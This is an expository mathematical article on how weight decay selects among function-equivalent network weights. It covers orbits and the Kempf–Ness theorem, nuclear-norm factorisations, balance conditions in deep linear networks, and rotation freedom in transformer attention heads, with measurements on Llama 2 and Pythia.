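# How weight decay chooses among equivalent weights, and what that says about hidden units

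## Equivalent weights, orbits and what a norm penalty can choose

A neural network computes a function with adjustable numbers called weights. In a small two-layer network, the input (a list of numbers) is multiplied by a matrix W₁, passed through a fixed function that acts on each coordinate separately, and then multiplied by a second matrix W₂. Each coordinate of the middle layer is a hidden unit, with its incoming weights in one row of W₁ and its outgoing weights in one column of W₂. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures the network's error on its data.

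Many settings of a network's weights, often whole continuous families of them, compute the same function and so fit the data equally well. Weight decay narrows the choice, up to a point, by adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights (the squared norm), which favours the smallest setting in each family. How far it narrows the choice matters to anyone trying to work out what each hidden unit in a trained network does. If an equally small setting computes the same function with quite different units, then the units in any one network are partly arbitrary.

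### Weight decay as a penalty and as shrinkage

Krogh and Hertz first proposed the penalty as a way to improve generalisation, according to the short history in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026). Write θ for the full list of weights, L for the loss and λ for the strength of the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖². The gradient of the penalty is λθ, so a plain gradient step of size η gives

θ − η(∇L + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L.

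Weight decay multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one at each step, and the optimiser then follows the loss. For plain stochastic gradient descent, this shrinkage is equivalent to adding a norm penalty to the loss. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that the two differ for methods that rescale the gradient. The important case is AdamW, which *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) describes as the standard reference optimiser for transformer language models. AdamW divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size and applies the shrinkage separately. When training settles, the shrinkage balances this rescaled gradient, so the weights generally do not minimise loss plus penalty. Theorems that are exact for the penalty are therefore only predictions for a network trained with AdamW, and measurements are needed to find out how well they hold.

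### Orbits and fibres

The simplest way to change a network's weights without changing its function is to swap two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such changes for the common building blocks of networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output the same. If the hidden layer has no nonlinearity, its incoming weights W₁ can be replaced by gW₁ and its outgoing weights W₂ by W₂g⁻¹ for any invertible matrix g, because W₂g⁻¹ · gW₁ = W₂W₁.

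The table lists four cases from Zhao and colleagues, and the last column shows how each affects the sum of squares. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped function, and batch normalisation rescales a unit's input to have mean zero and variance one across a batch of examples.

| Part of the network | Changes that keep the function | Those that also keep every sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers | any invertible g between them | rotations and reflections |
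| ReLU units | positive rescaling of each unit, reordering | reordering |
| Tanh units | sign flips, reordering | all of them |
| Incoming weights before batch normalisation | positive rescaling | none, apart from doing nothing |

The changes in each row form a group, because making one change after another gives a change in the same group, and every change has an inverse. The orbit of a weight setting is everything the group can reach from it. The fibre of a function is the set of all weight settings that compute it. An orbit always lies inside a fibre but may not fill it. The last column shows the remaining freedom, which consists of the changes that leave the penalty's value the same. The penalty therefore cannot choose among their results.

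### The smallest example

Take one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity, so that y = uvx. Only the product uv affects the function. Suppose it equals 6. Then (u, v) = (6, 1) has squared norm 37, (2, 3) has 13 and (√6, √6) has 12. Nothing does better than 12, because

u² + v² = (u − v)² + 2uv = (u − v)² + 12,

and the square vanishes only when u = v. That leaves (√6, √6) and its negative. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, give the argument for any product β: half the squared norm is at least |β|, and it reaches |β| only when both weights have size √|β|.

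The fibre here is the hyperbola uv = 6, which has two branches. The change (u, v) → (cu, v/c) moves a point along it, and if c may be any nonzero number, the whole hyperbola is one orbit. Any such c can be written as ±eᵗ, and with either sign the squared norm becomes u²e²ᵗ + v²e⁻²ᵗ. This is a convex function of t with a single minimum, where the two weights have equal size. So the penalty determines t but not the sign. *Real geometric invariant theory* (Böhm and Lafuente, 2017) uses the same example but admits only positive c, so a point and its negative lie on separate orbits, each with exactly one minimum.

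Training without weight decay does not move toward this lowest point. The slope of the loss is cv in u and cu in v, with the same number c in both, so in the limit of very small steps, u² and v² change at the same rate and u² − v² keeps its starting value. With weight decay of strength κ, the difference shrinks like e^(−2κt), whatever the loss. *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network* (Lindsey and Menon, 2025) proves the matrix version of both facts. At κ = 0.01, a network that starts at (6, 1), with a difference of 35, needs about 230 units of training time to bring it down to 0.35. If training stops earlier, the network is still lopsided, which may explain why a real model fails to match the theory.

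### The Kempf–Ness theorem

The hyperbola is an instance of a general theorem, which Kempf and Ness published in 1979 for complex vector spaces. Richardson and Slodowy extended it to real ones in 1990, and Böhm and Lafuente prove the real version from scratch. The theorem requires every change in the group to split into a stretch (multiplication by positive factors along perpendicular axes) followed by a change that preserves the norm. Invertible matrices between linear layers and positive rescalings of ReLU units meet this condition, but a group that contains a shear without its transpose does not.

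For such a group, a critical point of the norm on an orbit is a point where small changes from the group leave the norm unchanged to first order. Every critical point is a global minimum of the norm on its orbit, and all the other minima on that orbit can be reached from it by norm-preserving changes alone.

To prove this, let v be the critical point. Any other point of the orbit has the form k·exp(A)v, where A is a symmetric matrix, exp(A) is a stretch and k preserves the norm. Since k doesn't affect the norm, we only need to follow d(t) = ‖exp(tA)v‖² from t = 0 to t = 1. Its second derivative is 4‖A exp(tA)v‖², which is never negative, so d is convex. Its slope at t = 0 is zero because v is critical, so d never decreases between 0 and 1. If the other point has the same norm as v, then d must be constant. Then Av = 0, so the stretch leaves v fixed and the other point is kv.

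Garg and Oliveira (2018), in *Recent progress on scaling algorithms and applications*, single out the step from local to global as remarkable. The convexity appears only along the paths that the group traces out. The fibre itself is not convex in the usual sense, because the midpoint of (√6, √6) and (−√6, −√6) is (0, 0), which computes y = 0 and so lies outside the fibre.

Within one orbit, weight decay therefore removes all of the stretching freedom and none of the rotation freedom. Two hidden units are enough to show the effect. Kobialka and colleagues analyse the linear network with M hidden units, y = (a₁b₁ + … + a_M b_M)x, where aₘ is the incoming and bₘ the outgoing weight of unit m. If the products aₘbₘ must sum to 6, the minimum-norm points are a = b = √6·v, where v is any vector of length one. With M = 2 and v = (1, 0), the first unit contributes the whole 6 and the second nothing.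 With v = (0.6, 0.8), the contributions are 2.16 and 3.84. Both points have squared norm 12, as does every other choice of v, so the penalty doesn't determine how much the first unit contributes, which can be anything from 0 to 6.

More weight decay would not help, since the penalty is equal at all these points. Removing the rotations requires changing the penalty or the network. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) changes the network by combining each trainable matrix with fixed ones. It cites a proof that random fixed matrices almost surely remove reflection symmetries of the loss under weight decay. ReLU units already rule out general rotations. In a two-layer ReLU network where no two units switch on along the same boundary, the same penalty leaves only the order of the units undetermined. If the network has spare units, Kobialka and colleagues show that several parallel copies can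 replace one ReLU unit and divide its squared norm in any proportion without changing the function or the total norm.

### Where the rule stops

An orbit has a point of smallest norm exactly when it is closed, meaning that it contains every point its members approach. In the scalar network, the orbit of v = 0 and u = 5 is not closed, because rescaling can bring u as near to zero as one likes but never to zero. The fibre still has a smallest point, because (0, 0) also computes the zero function. With batch normalisation, shrinking the incoming weights always lowers the norm without changing the function, but weights of exactly zero give zero divided by zero, so even the fibre has no smallest point. The penalty then mainly affects the speed of learning. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes how weight decay drives all normalised layers towards the same ratio of gradient to weight.

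A fibre may also be larger than an orbit. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single unit ReLU(ax + b) with a one-number input, where (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1) both compute zero everywhere but no rescaling leads from one to the other. The penalty is still smaller at (0, 0), but these points lie in different orbits, and Kempf–Ness applies only within one orbit. Under certain conditions, the function a tanh network computes determines its weights up to order and sign. For two-layer ReLU networks, Petzka and colleagues proved that reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve the function, provided no two units switch on along the same boundary. In quadratic networks with trained output weights, where the hidden units square their input, the fibre can be much larger than the orbit, and the penalty can then choose among different hidden units.

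### One penalty, two choices

So far the function has stayed fixed, but in training the penalty changes it too. Suppose the data alone would give a product of 6, with loss (uv − 6)², and add the penalty λ(u² + v²). The smallest value of u² + v² for a given product β is 2|β|, so training in effect minimises (β − 6)² + 2λ|β|. For λ between 0 and 6, the minimum is at β = 6 − λ. At λ = 1, training ends at (√5, √5) or its negative, and the network computes 5x instead of 6x. At λ = 6 or more, both weights are zero.

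The same two steps work for any network whose functions have minimum-norm points. Let N(f) be the smallest squared norm in the fibre of a function f. The first step is to choose a function that minimises the loss plus λN(f), and the second is to choose a minimum-norm point in its fibre. For two-layer linear networks, N(f) is twice the nuclear norm of W₂W₁, which is the sum of its singular values. A result about N(f) may explain why a trained network computes a simple function without determining what its hidden units do.

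The pull of weight decay has one part along the fibre and another across it. At (6, 1) the part along the fibre is almost three times as large as the part across. At (√6, √6) the pull is entirely across, so once a network is balanced, all the shrinkage changes the function. Lindsey and Menon suggest, as a heuristic, an idealised picture in which balancing is fast and learning is slow. With a small κ the order could easily be reversed, since the rate of balancing is only 2κ.

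### Identified units and interpretable units

A hidden unit is identified if the function and the penalty together determine it, up to sign and order. It is interpretable if it corresponds to something in the task or the data. Neither property implies the other. If a tanh network is fitted to random labels, its units are fully identified under the conditions mentioned above, but the labels contain no structure for them to correspond to. A unit in a linear network may happen to line up with a real feature, even though a rotation would mix it with its neighbours without increasing the norm.

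Three tests help to distinguish the claims. One is whether a unit is still present after every change to the weights that preserves both the function and the norm. This test is mathematical and requires knowing the whole fibre, meaning all the weights that compute the same function, because a unit can pass when only reorderings are considered and fail when another symmetry is found. The units of the linear network with M = 2 fail this test.

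Another test is whether the unit matches the features that generated the data. These are usually known only in synthetic tasks, where the experimenter wrote the rule. A match is evidence that the unit is meaningful, but this evidence applies to natural data only as far as the two settings are alike, which can be hard to judge.

The remaining test is whether the unit changes under another reasonable penalty. In the example with M = 2, replacing the sum of squares with the sum of absolute values makes the minimum 2√6, which the network reaches only when one unit computes the whole function and the other is zero. The units are now identified, up to sign and order, although the function is still 6x. They are identified because the new penalty favours zeros, which may or may not suit the task. Other changes of penalty can leave the set of minimisers unchanged. Lindsey and Menon consider deep linear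 networks with square layers and an invertible product, and replace the sum of squares with a sum of Schatten p-norms, which depend only on each layer's singular values. For p above 1 they obtain the same set of minimisers, rotations included, and they leave the case p = 1 open.

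## Two-layer linear networks and the nuclear norm

In a two-layer linear network, the smallest squared norm of the weights that produce a given end-to-end matrix is twice the matrix's nuclear norm. The short proof also gives every weight setting that reaches this minimum, and so shows what weight decay does not determine about the hidden units.

Write the network as y = ABx, with h hidden units. Row i of B, written bᵢ, holds the incoming weights of unit i, and column i of A, written aᵢ, holds its outgoing weights. The function depends only on the product

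M = AB = a₁b₁ᵀ + … + a_h b_hᵀ,

which has one term for each unit. Replacing A by AG and B by G⁻¹B leaves M the same for any invertible h × h matrix G. If G is diagonal, it only rescales the units and each term stays as it was. Most other choices of G change the terms, so the same function comes from different hidden units.

### The smallest factors of a matrix

The proof uses the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular and have length one, as do those of V, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the r positive singular values of M. With Frobenius norms throughout, and tr for the sum of the diagonal entries, any factors with AB = M satisfy

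nuclear norm of M = tr(UᵀABV) ≤ ‖UᵀA‖ ‖BV‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because projecting a matrix onto the columns of U or V cannot increase its norm, and the last holds because (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² is never negative.

To find the minimum-norm points, ask when all three inequalities become equalities. The columns of A must then lie in the span of U and the rows of B in the span of V, and BV must be the transpose of UᵀA. Call UᵀA = C. It follows that A = UC and B = CᵀVᵀ, so M = UCCᵀVᵀ and CCᵀ = Σ. The matrices C with this property are exactly Σ^(1/2)Q, where Q has r perpendicular rows of length one. Every minimum-norm point therefore has the form

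A = UΣ^(1/2)Q, B = QᵀΣ^(1/2)Vᵀ.

If the network has exactly r hidden units, Q can be any rotation or reflection. If it has more, Q also determines how the r directions spread over the h units. With fewer than r units, the network can't compute M. The function determines M, but both the function and the penalty are the same for every Q.

### Three factorisations of diag(4, 1)

The matrix M = diag(4, 1) multiplies the first input by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. Its nuclear norm is 5, so half the sum of the squared weights is at least 5 for any pair of factors. The table compares three networks with two hidden units. Rotating the second by 45 degrees gives the third, in which A has the columns (√2, 1/√2) and (−√2, 1/√2), and B = Aᵀ.

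| Factors | Cost | What unit 1 adds to the two outputs | What unit 2 adds to the two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = I, B = M | 9.5 | 4x₁ and 0 | 0 and x₂ |
| A = B = diag(2, 1) | 5 | 4x₁ and 0 | 0 and x₂ |
| The same, rotated by 45 degrees | 5 | 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + ½x₂ | 2x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + ½x₂ |

Lowering the penalty from 9.5 to 5 only rescales the first unit, and each unit still does what it did before. The rotation doesn't change the penalty, but it makes both units respond to both inputs, whereas each had handled only one. Their contributions to the unwanted cross terms cancel. Someone who inspected the rotated network unit by unit might well conclude that it mixes the two inputs, although the function keeps them separate.

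Other ways of mixing the units do raise the penalty. Applying the shear G with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) to the factors diag(2, 1) gives a penalty of 7.5. Rescaling each unit of the sheared network to minimize the penalty makes its incoming and outgoing norms equal but lowers the penalty only to about 6.7, so equal norms for every unit are not enough to reach the minimum.

Weight decay also fixes the lengths of the hidden vectors and the angles between them. For two inputs x and x′, the hidden vectors Bx and Bx′ have the inner product xᵀBᵀBx′, and at every minimum-norm point BᵀB = VΣVᵀ, which doesn't depend on Q. In the example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give perpendicular hidden vectors of lengths 2 and 1 in both balanced networks. With A = I and B = M, the lengths are 4 and 1. A measurement that uses only these lengths and angles therefore has the same value at every minimum, whereas the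 activity of a single unit depends on which rotation the network has.

### Penalised training and the nuclear norm

Let f(M) be the loss of a network that computes M. The two problems to compare are

- minimise f(AB) + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) over all factors with h hidden units;
- minimise f(M) + λ · (nuclear norm of M) over all matrices M of rank at most h.

Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* that both problems have the same minimum value. If A and B solve the factor problem, then AB solves the matrix problem. Conversely, if M solves the matrix problem, then splitting M into balanced factors solves the factor problem. Other factors of the same M give a higher objective value.

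The rank limit has no effect once h is at least the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of outputs. If f is also convex, the matrix problem is convex, even though the factor problem is not. The equivalence concerns global minima, so it does not guarantee that gradient descent on the factors finds one.

In machine learning, the idea goes back to *Maximum-Margin Matrix Factorization* (2004), in which Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola tried to predict people's preferences from the preferences of others. Earlier methods usually limited the number of columns in the two factors. Limiting the norms of the factors instead let them pose the problem as a semidefinite program, which is convex. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo later used the same identity to study when minimising the nuclear norm recovers the matrix of lowest rank. The factors are determined only up to a rotation, which matters a good deal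 for interpreting the columns of A but did not affect either group's work, because both were interested in the product M.

### The balance condition and its decay

There is a test for minimum norm that needs no singular value decomposition. Stretch the factors by G = exp(tS), where S is symmetric. At t = 0 the cost changes at the rate

tr(S(AᵀA − BBᵀ)).

At a minimum this must be zero for every symmetric S. Choosing S = AᵀA − BBᵀ turns the rate into the sum of the squared entries of that matrix, so the matrix itself must be zero:

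AᵀA = BBᵀ.

This is the balance condition. Its diagonal entries require each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to have equal length. Its off-diagonal entries require aᵢ·aⱼ = bᵢ·bⱼ for every pair of units, a requirement the rescaled shear does not meet.

Balance is also sufficient for reaching the lower bound. If AᵀA = BBᵀ, then MᵀM = BᵀAᵀAB = (BᵀB)², so the singular values of M are the eigenvalues of BᵀB and add up to ‖B‖². Since ‖A‖² = ‖B‖², the penalty ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is equal to that sum. This holds whether or not M has full rank.

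Now let D = AᵀA − BBᵀ measure the imbalance during training, and let P be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. By the chain rule, the gradient is PBᵀ for A and AᵀP for B. In gradient flow, the limit of very small training steps, AᵀA and BBᵀ both change at the rate

−(AᵀPBᵀ + BPᵀA),

so their difference D stays constant. Weight decay of strength κ adds −κA to the motion of A and −κB to that of B. This adds −2κAᵀA to the rate for AᵀA and −2κBBᵀ to the rate for BBᵀ. Hence dD/dt = −2κD, and

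D(t) = e^(−2κt) D(0).

The equation for D does not contain P, so every entry of D decays at the same rate, regardless of the loss or the stage of training. For the factors I and M of M = diag(4, 1), the imbalance is diag(−15, 0), and it would stay at that value without weight decay. The measurements on attention heads in the next section show how close real training runs get to zero imbalance.

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, compute the curvature of the penalised loss around its minimum and find the same division into stretches and rotations. Their penalty is β times the sum of squares, so κ = 2β. The curvature is 4β in the directions that break the balance, which agrees with the decay rate 2κ. (Their printed decay formula has 2β in the exponent, but 4β follows from their loss.) For a network with three inputs, three hidden units, three outputs and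 a full-rank product, they find that 3 of the 18 directions in weight space are completely flat. Rotations in three dimensions have three degrees of freedom, so they account for all the flat directions.

A balanced network isn't proof that weight decay balanced it. If all the weights start very small, D starts close to zero, and gradient flow keeps it there even without a penalty.

The starting weights also determine the rotation. Suppose one run starts from A and B and another from AQ and QᵀB, where Q is a rotation. Plain gradient descent, with or without weight decay, keeps the two runs related by the same Q at every step. If the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with one variance per layer, the original and rotated starts are equally likely, and so are their results. Plain gradient descent therefore favours no set of hidden units over its rotations, and two runs that learn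 the same function will usually end with different units. AdamW lacks this symmetry because it rescales each weight's update separately. It could favour some rotations, but we can't tell which from the theorems about the norm.

### Deeper networks

For a network with N layers W₁ to W_N, each hidden layer has its own imbalance, Gₖ = WₖWₖᵀ − Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁. Lindsey and Menon prove that when the layers are square and their product X = W_N…W₁ has full rank, the factorisations of X with minimum norm are exactly those with every Gₖ equal to zero. They need full rank because it puts every factorisation of X on one orbit, so the Kempf–Ness theorem applies to all of them.

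Lindsey and Menon also study weights that move within the fibre, with X fixed, along the steepest descent of half their squared norm. Each imbalance then shrinks exactly as e^(−2t), at any depth and for any X of full rank. This is the law from the last section with κ = 1, even though M moves in ordinary training. The rates agree because motion perpendicular to the fibre, whether it comes from the loss or from weight decay, leaves the imbalance unchanged.

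Simulating this flow requires solving a system of linear equations at every step. Lindsey and Menon give an easier flow to simulate, in which Wₖ changes at the rate 2(WₖGₖ₋₁ − GₖWₖ), with G₀ and G_N set to zero. This flow also keeps the product fixed and ends at a balanced point, so one could use it to balance a trained linear network without changing its function.

The minimum-norm points form an orbit under rotations and reflections, which can be chosen independently for each hidden layer. (For complex weights, unitary matrices take their place.) Lindsey and Menon describe selecting this orbit as a form of Occam's razor, since it contains the simplest descriptions of X. They single out one member, whose inner layers all equal the diagonal matrix Σ^(1/N), as free of superfluous information. The penalty is the same everywhere on the orbit, so there is no particular reason to expect a trained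 network to end up at that member, although it is a reasonable choice of representative.

Kotwal and Menon (2026), in *Special Lagrangian Cones in Deep Learning*, write the balanced weights in a form that makes the freedom easy to see. If all the layers are invertible, there is one positive-definite symmetric matrix P, shared by all of them, such that

Wₖ = VₖPVₖ₋₁ᵀ,

where each Vₖ is a rotation or reflection and V₀ is the identity. In the product W_N…W₁, each inner Vₖᵀ meets its own Vₖ and cancels, which leaves V_N P^N. The function therefore determines P and V_N. It places no restriction on V₁ to V_(N−1), and neither does the penalty, because rotating a matrix doesn't change its Frobenius norm. Adding a layer adds another free rotation.

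Spare hidden units add even more freedom. Ladewig and colleagues' curvature calculation gives r(h − r) + r(r − 1)/2 flat directions for each hidden layer, where r is the rank of the product and h is the number of units. A layer of 64 units in a network of rank 8 has 476 flat directions, and three such layers have 1,428 in total.

Depth does change how the penalty ranks functions. For L layers, each at least as wide as the rank of M, Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, show that the smallest possible cost is

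(L/2)(σ₁^(2/L) + … + σ_r^(2/L)),

where σ₁ to σ_r are the singular values of M. The sum in brackets is the Schatten-2/L penalty, and for L = 2 the formula gives the nuclear norm. (Balzano and colleagues print the factor as 2/L, which is the same at L = 2 but wrong for deeper networks. Three scalar weights of 1 have product 1 and cost 3/2, not 2/3.)

One proof of the lower bound starts from an inequality of Horn. If we list each layer's singular values from largest to smallest and multiply those in the same position, the sum of the 2/L-th powers of these products is at least the sum of the 2/L-th powers of M's singular values. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, each of those powers of the products is at most the average of the squared singular values in that position. Adding the averages gives 1/L times the sum of all the squared weights, and multiplying by L/2 gives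 the result. Balanced layers reach the bound because each has the singular values σᵢ^(1/L). The argument doesn't require M to have full rank, so it covers cases that the single-orbit proof leaves out.

Compare diag(4, 1) with diag(5, 0). Both have nuclear norm 5, so a two-layer network can compute either with the same minimum penalty. With four layers, the minimum penalty is 6 for diag(4, 1) and about 4.5 for diag(5, 0), so weight decay favors the matrix of lower rank. As L grows, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every positive σ, so the sum in brackets approaches the rank of M.

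This preference can affect the solution only when there is a tradeoff between fit and size, or when several fits are possible, and even then it may make no difference. Wang and colleagues find that when linear networks must fit all their training targets exactly, the best end-to-end matrix at every depth is the ordinary minimum-norm least-squares solution. Any other exact fit has singular values at least as large, so raising them all to a smaller power doesn't change which matrix is best.

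### Shrinking and deleting directions

The penalty also changes the function by shrinking singular values and, if it is strong enough, removing them. Take the loss ½‖M − Φ‖², where Φ is the matrix that fits the data best. For two layers and enough hidden units, Balzano and colleagues give the solution as Φ with λ subtracted from each singular value, stopping at zero. If Φ = diag(4, 1), then λ = 0.5 gives diag(3.5, 0.5) and λ = 1 gives diag(3, 0). Ladewig and colleagues describe these disappearances as phase transitions, assuming that the covariance of the inputs and their covariance with the targets share the same singular directions. With one hidden layer, each direction shrinks continuously to zero, and the weakest reaches it first. With more hidden layers, a direction drops to zero abruptly, because zero is always a local minimum for its singular value. For two hidden layers, uncorrelated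 inputs of variance one and a direction whose singular value in the data is 0.95, their formulas imply that a non-zero solution exists for β below about 0.44 but has a lower penalized loss than zero only below about 0.37. A network that has already lost the direction can stay without it even below 0.37. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as hysteresis, which occurs in linear networks with three or more layers. Noise in training can push the network out of the worse minimum, though Ladewig and colleagues expect such escapes to be rare.

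Weight decay can remove a singular direction without removing a hidden unit. In the example with λ = 1, the network computes diag(3, 0), and two hidden units can share the one remaining nonzero entry in any proportion, just as they could in the network with a single input and output. A linear network under strong weight decay can therefore keep only one singular direction while all its hidden units stay active, so the number of active units is a poor guide to how many directions it has learned.

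## Attention heads: how far trained transformers follow the balance rule

Every attention head in a transformer contains two linear factorisations of the kind in the last section. A head lets each token of a text (a word or part of a word) collect information from other tokens. Its query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K turn the vectors x and y of two tokens into a query W_Qx and a key W_Ky. The inner product of the two is a score,

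(W_Qx)·(W_Ky) = xᵀW_QᵀW_Ky,

which determines how much the first token takes from the second. What it takes is W_OW_Vy, where W_V is the value matrix and W_O the output matrix. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, but the head still uses its four matrices only through the products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V.

For any invertible G, replacing W_K by GW_K and W_Q by the transpose of G⁻¹ times W_Q leaves every score the same. Values and outputs have the same freedom. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, apply the nuclear norm theorem to both products. They show that wherever the gradient of the loss plus penalty is zero,

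W_QW_Qᵀ = W_KW_Kᵀ and W_OᵀW_O = W_VW_Vᵀ.

Applying the same rotation to queries and keys preserves the balance condition from the last section, and so does rotating the values if W_O undoes the rotation. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) describes these as two independent rotation groups in each head. Such a rotation can therefore mix a query coordinate that responds only to verbs with other query coordinates without changing the attention scores or the weight decay penalty.

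Some models let a group of query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. All the heads in such a group must then share the same value rotation (*GaugeQuant*, 2026). The balance condition also applies to the group as a whole, so the squared norms of its query matrices must add up to the squared norm of the key matrix. When four query heads share a key matrix, a typical query matrix in a balanced group therefore has half the norm of the key matrix.

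### Rotary position embeddings

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) make the score depend on how far apart two tokens are. They split the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotate pair j at position t by the angle tθⱼ, where θⱼ is the frequency of that pair. In the score, only the distance τ between the tokens matters:

xᵀW_QᵀR(τ)W_Ky,

where R(τ) rotates each pair by τθⱼ.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) works out which changes to the queries and keys leave every score the same. If a matrix Λ acts on the queries and Λ′ on the keys, the scores stay the same when ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) for all τ. At τ = 0, this makes Λ′ the inverse transpose of Λ, as before. For the other distances, Λ′ must also commute with every R(τ). If all the frequencies differ, such a matrix can't mix one pair with another, and within a pair it can only rotate and scale. With each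 pair written as a complex number, the change multiplies the keys by re^(iφ) and the queries by (1/r)e^(iφ). Pairs that share a frequency can still mix with each other.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that these scalings, the value–output freedom and reorderings of the heads make up the full symmetry of rotary attention. The value–output freedom stays as large as before because it doesn't depend on the position encoding, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out.

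For each pair, the penalty is r² times the squared norm of the key weights plus 1/r² times that of the query weights. It is smallest when the two terms are equal, which fixes r but leaves the angle φ free. The table gives the number of free parameters in a head with 128 coordinates.

| Part of the head | Changes that keep the function | Freedom left at minimum norm |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys without RoPE | 16,384 | 8,128 (rotations) |
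| Queries and keys with RoPE, all frequencies different | 128 | 64 (one angle per pair) |
| Values and outputs | 16,384 | 8,128 (rotations) |

*GaugeQuant* searches for rotations that make a model easier to store at low precision, but it does not search over the 64 angles because they are too few to help much. The reduction is substantial for interpretation, because the length of a query within one frequency pair is the same at every minimum-norm point of the orbit. The pair is therefore a well-defined object to study, although its two coordinates are not.

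RoPE also changes what balance means for queries and keys. Suppose a head has a single rotary pair, with W_Q = diag(2, 1) and W_K = diag(1, 2). Their product is diag(2, 2), which has nuclear norm 4, while half the sum of the squared weights is 5. Without RoPE, weight decay could lower the 5 to 4 by making both matrices √2 times the identity. With RoPE, that change would alter the scores at nonzero distances, and 5 is already the minimum because the pair's query and key weights have equal norms. A gap between the nuclear norm and half the sum of squares therefore doesn't prove that a rotary head is unbalanced.

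### Normalised queries and keys

Some models divide each query and each key by its length before taking the inner product. Multiplying W_Q alone by a positive number then leaves the function unchanged, so shrinking W_Q always lowers the penalty and there is no minimum-norm point, as with batch normalisation. Stretching some coordinates more than others changes the function, but applying the same rotation to queries and keys still preserves it. Under RoPE, this rotation must act within each coordinate pair, with one angle per pair. If the model also multiplies each normalised coordinate by a learned gain, these rotations generally change the function too when the gains are unequal.

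Here, weight decay sets the size of the weights during training. When the scale of the weights doesn't affect the loss, the gradient is perpendicular to them, so each step tends to lengthen them while decay shortens them. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) treats training as a random walk and estimates that under AdamW the two effects cancel when the norm is near √(ηC/2λ), where η is the learning rate, λ the decay strength and C the number of weights. Query and key matrices of the same size should then end up with about the same norm, but only because they have the same number of weights, so equal norms in such a model are not evidence for the balance rule.

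### How long balancing takes

By the decay law from the last section, each plain gradient step multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − 2ηλ. With a learning rate of η = 0.001 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, the imbalance falls by a factor of e² in 10,000 steps and by a factor of 100 in 23,000. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the factor of 100 takes 77,000 steps. If the learning rate changes during training, the total decay depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Kobayashi and colleagues also analyse noisy training with momentum, but in that case they can guarantee the exponential fall only until the imbalance reaches a floor.

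Decay alone cannot make two matrices more equal in relative terms, because it shrinks both by the same factor. It does so only in combination with the gradient. In the scalar network with weights 6 and 1, decay that halves the squared weights takes them from 36 and 1 to 18 and 0.5. If gradient flow then restores the product of the weights to 6, it adds about 1.4 to each square, and the weights become 4.4 and 1.4. Balancing therefore requires updates that add equally to both squared norms, which gradient flow does but AdamW generally does not.

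### Measurements on trained models

Kobayashi and colleagues first trained a two-layer transformer with AdamW to recall which token had followed a given token earlier in a sequence. With weight decay, the imbalance between the value and output matrices fell towards zero, faster when decay was stronger, and half the sum of their squared weights approached the nuclear norm of their product. The query and key matrices behaved similarly. This is good evidence that decay can balance the weights of a small model trained with AdamW.

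They then examined pretrained models, including a vision transformer and Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. In the first head of each Llama layer, the squared lengths of matching query and key rows were mostly equal, and so were those of matching value rows and output columns. They also plotted half the sum of squares against the nuclear norm for all heads in all layers and found that the two "almost perfectly coincide", though they didn't report a figure for the gap.

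The match is only limited evidence that weight decay balanced the heads. Llama's heads have 128 coordinates and take inputs with 4,096. If the entries of W_Q and W_K start as independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance, half the sum of squares exceeds the nuclear norm by only about 0.8 per cent before training, because rows that long are nearly perpendicular to each other and nearly equal in length. Training could have broken the match, so the plot shows that the heads stayed close to balance, but not that weight decay brought them there. Gradient flow preserves balance without any decay, and *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) confirms this for queries and keys. Llama 2 also uses RoPE, so the theory doesn't require the two numbers to be equal for its queries and keys.

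*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) compared the norms of whole query and key matrices over the training of the Pythia language models, whose developers released checkpoints from the first step to the last. In all four models plotted, the two norms started within 0.3 per cent of each other. They stayed within about 4 per cent in the model with 1 billion parameters, but drifted apart by a factor of up to 6.4 in the one with 410 million, mostly in deep layers. At that ratio, the sum of the squared norms is 3.3 times the minimum that simple rescaling could reach. Position embeddings can't explain the excess, because rescaling a whole matrix pair is compatible with RoPE.

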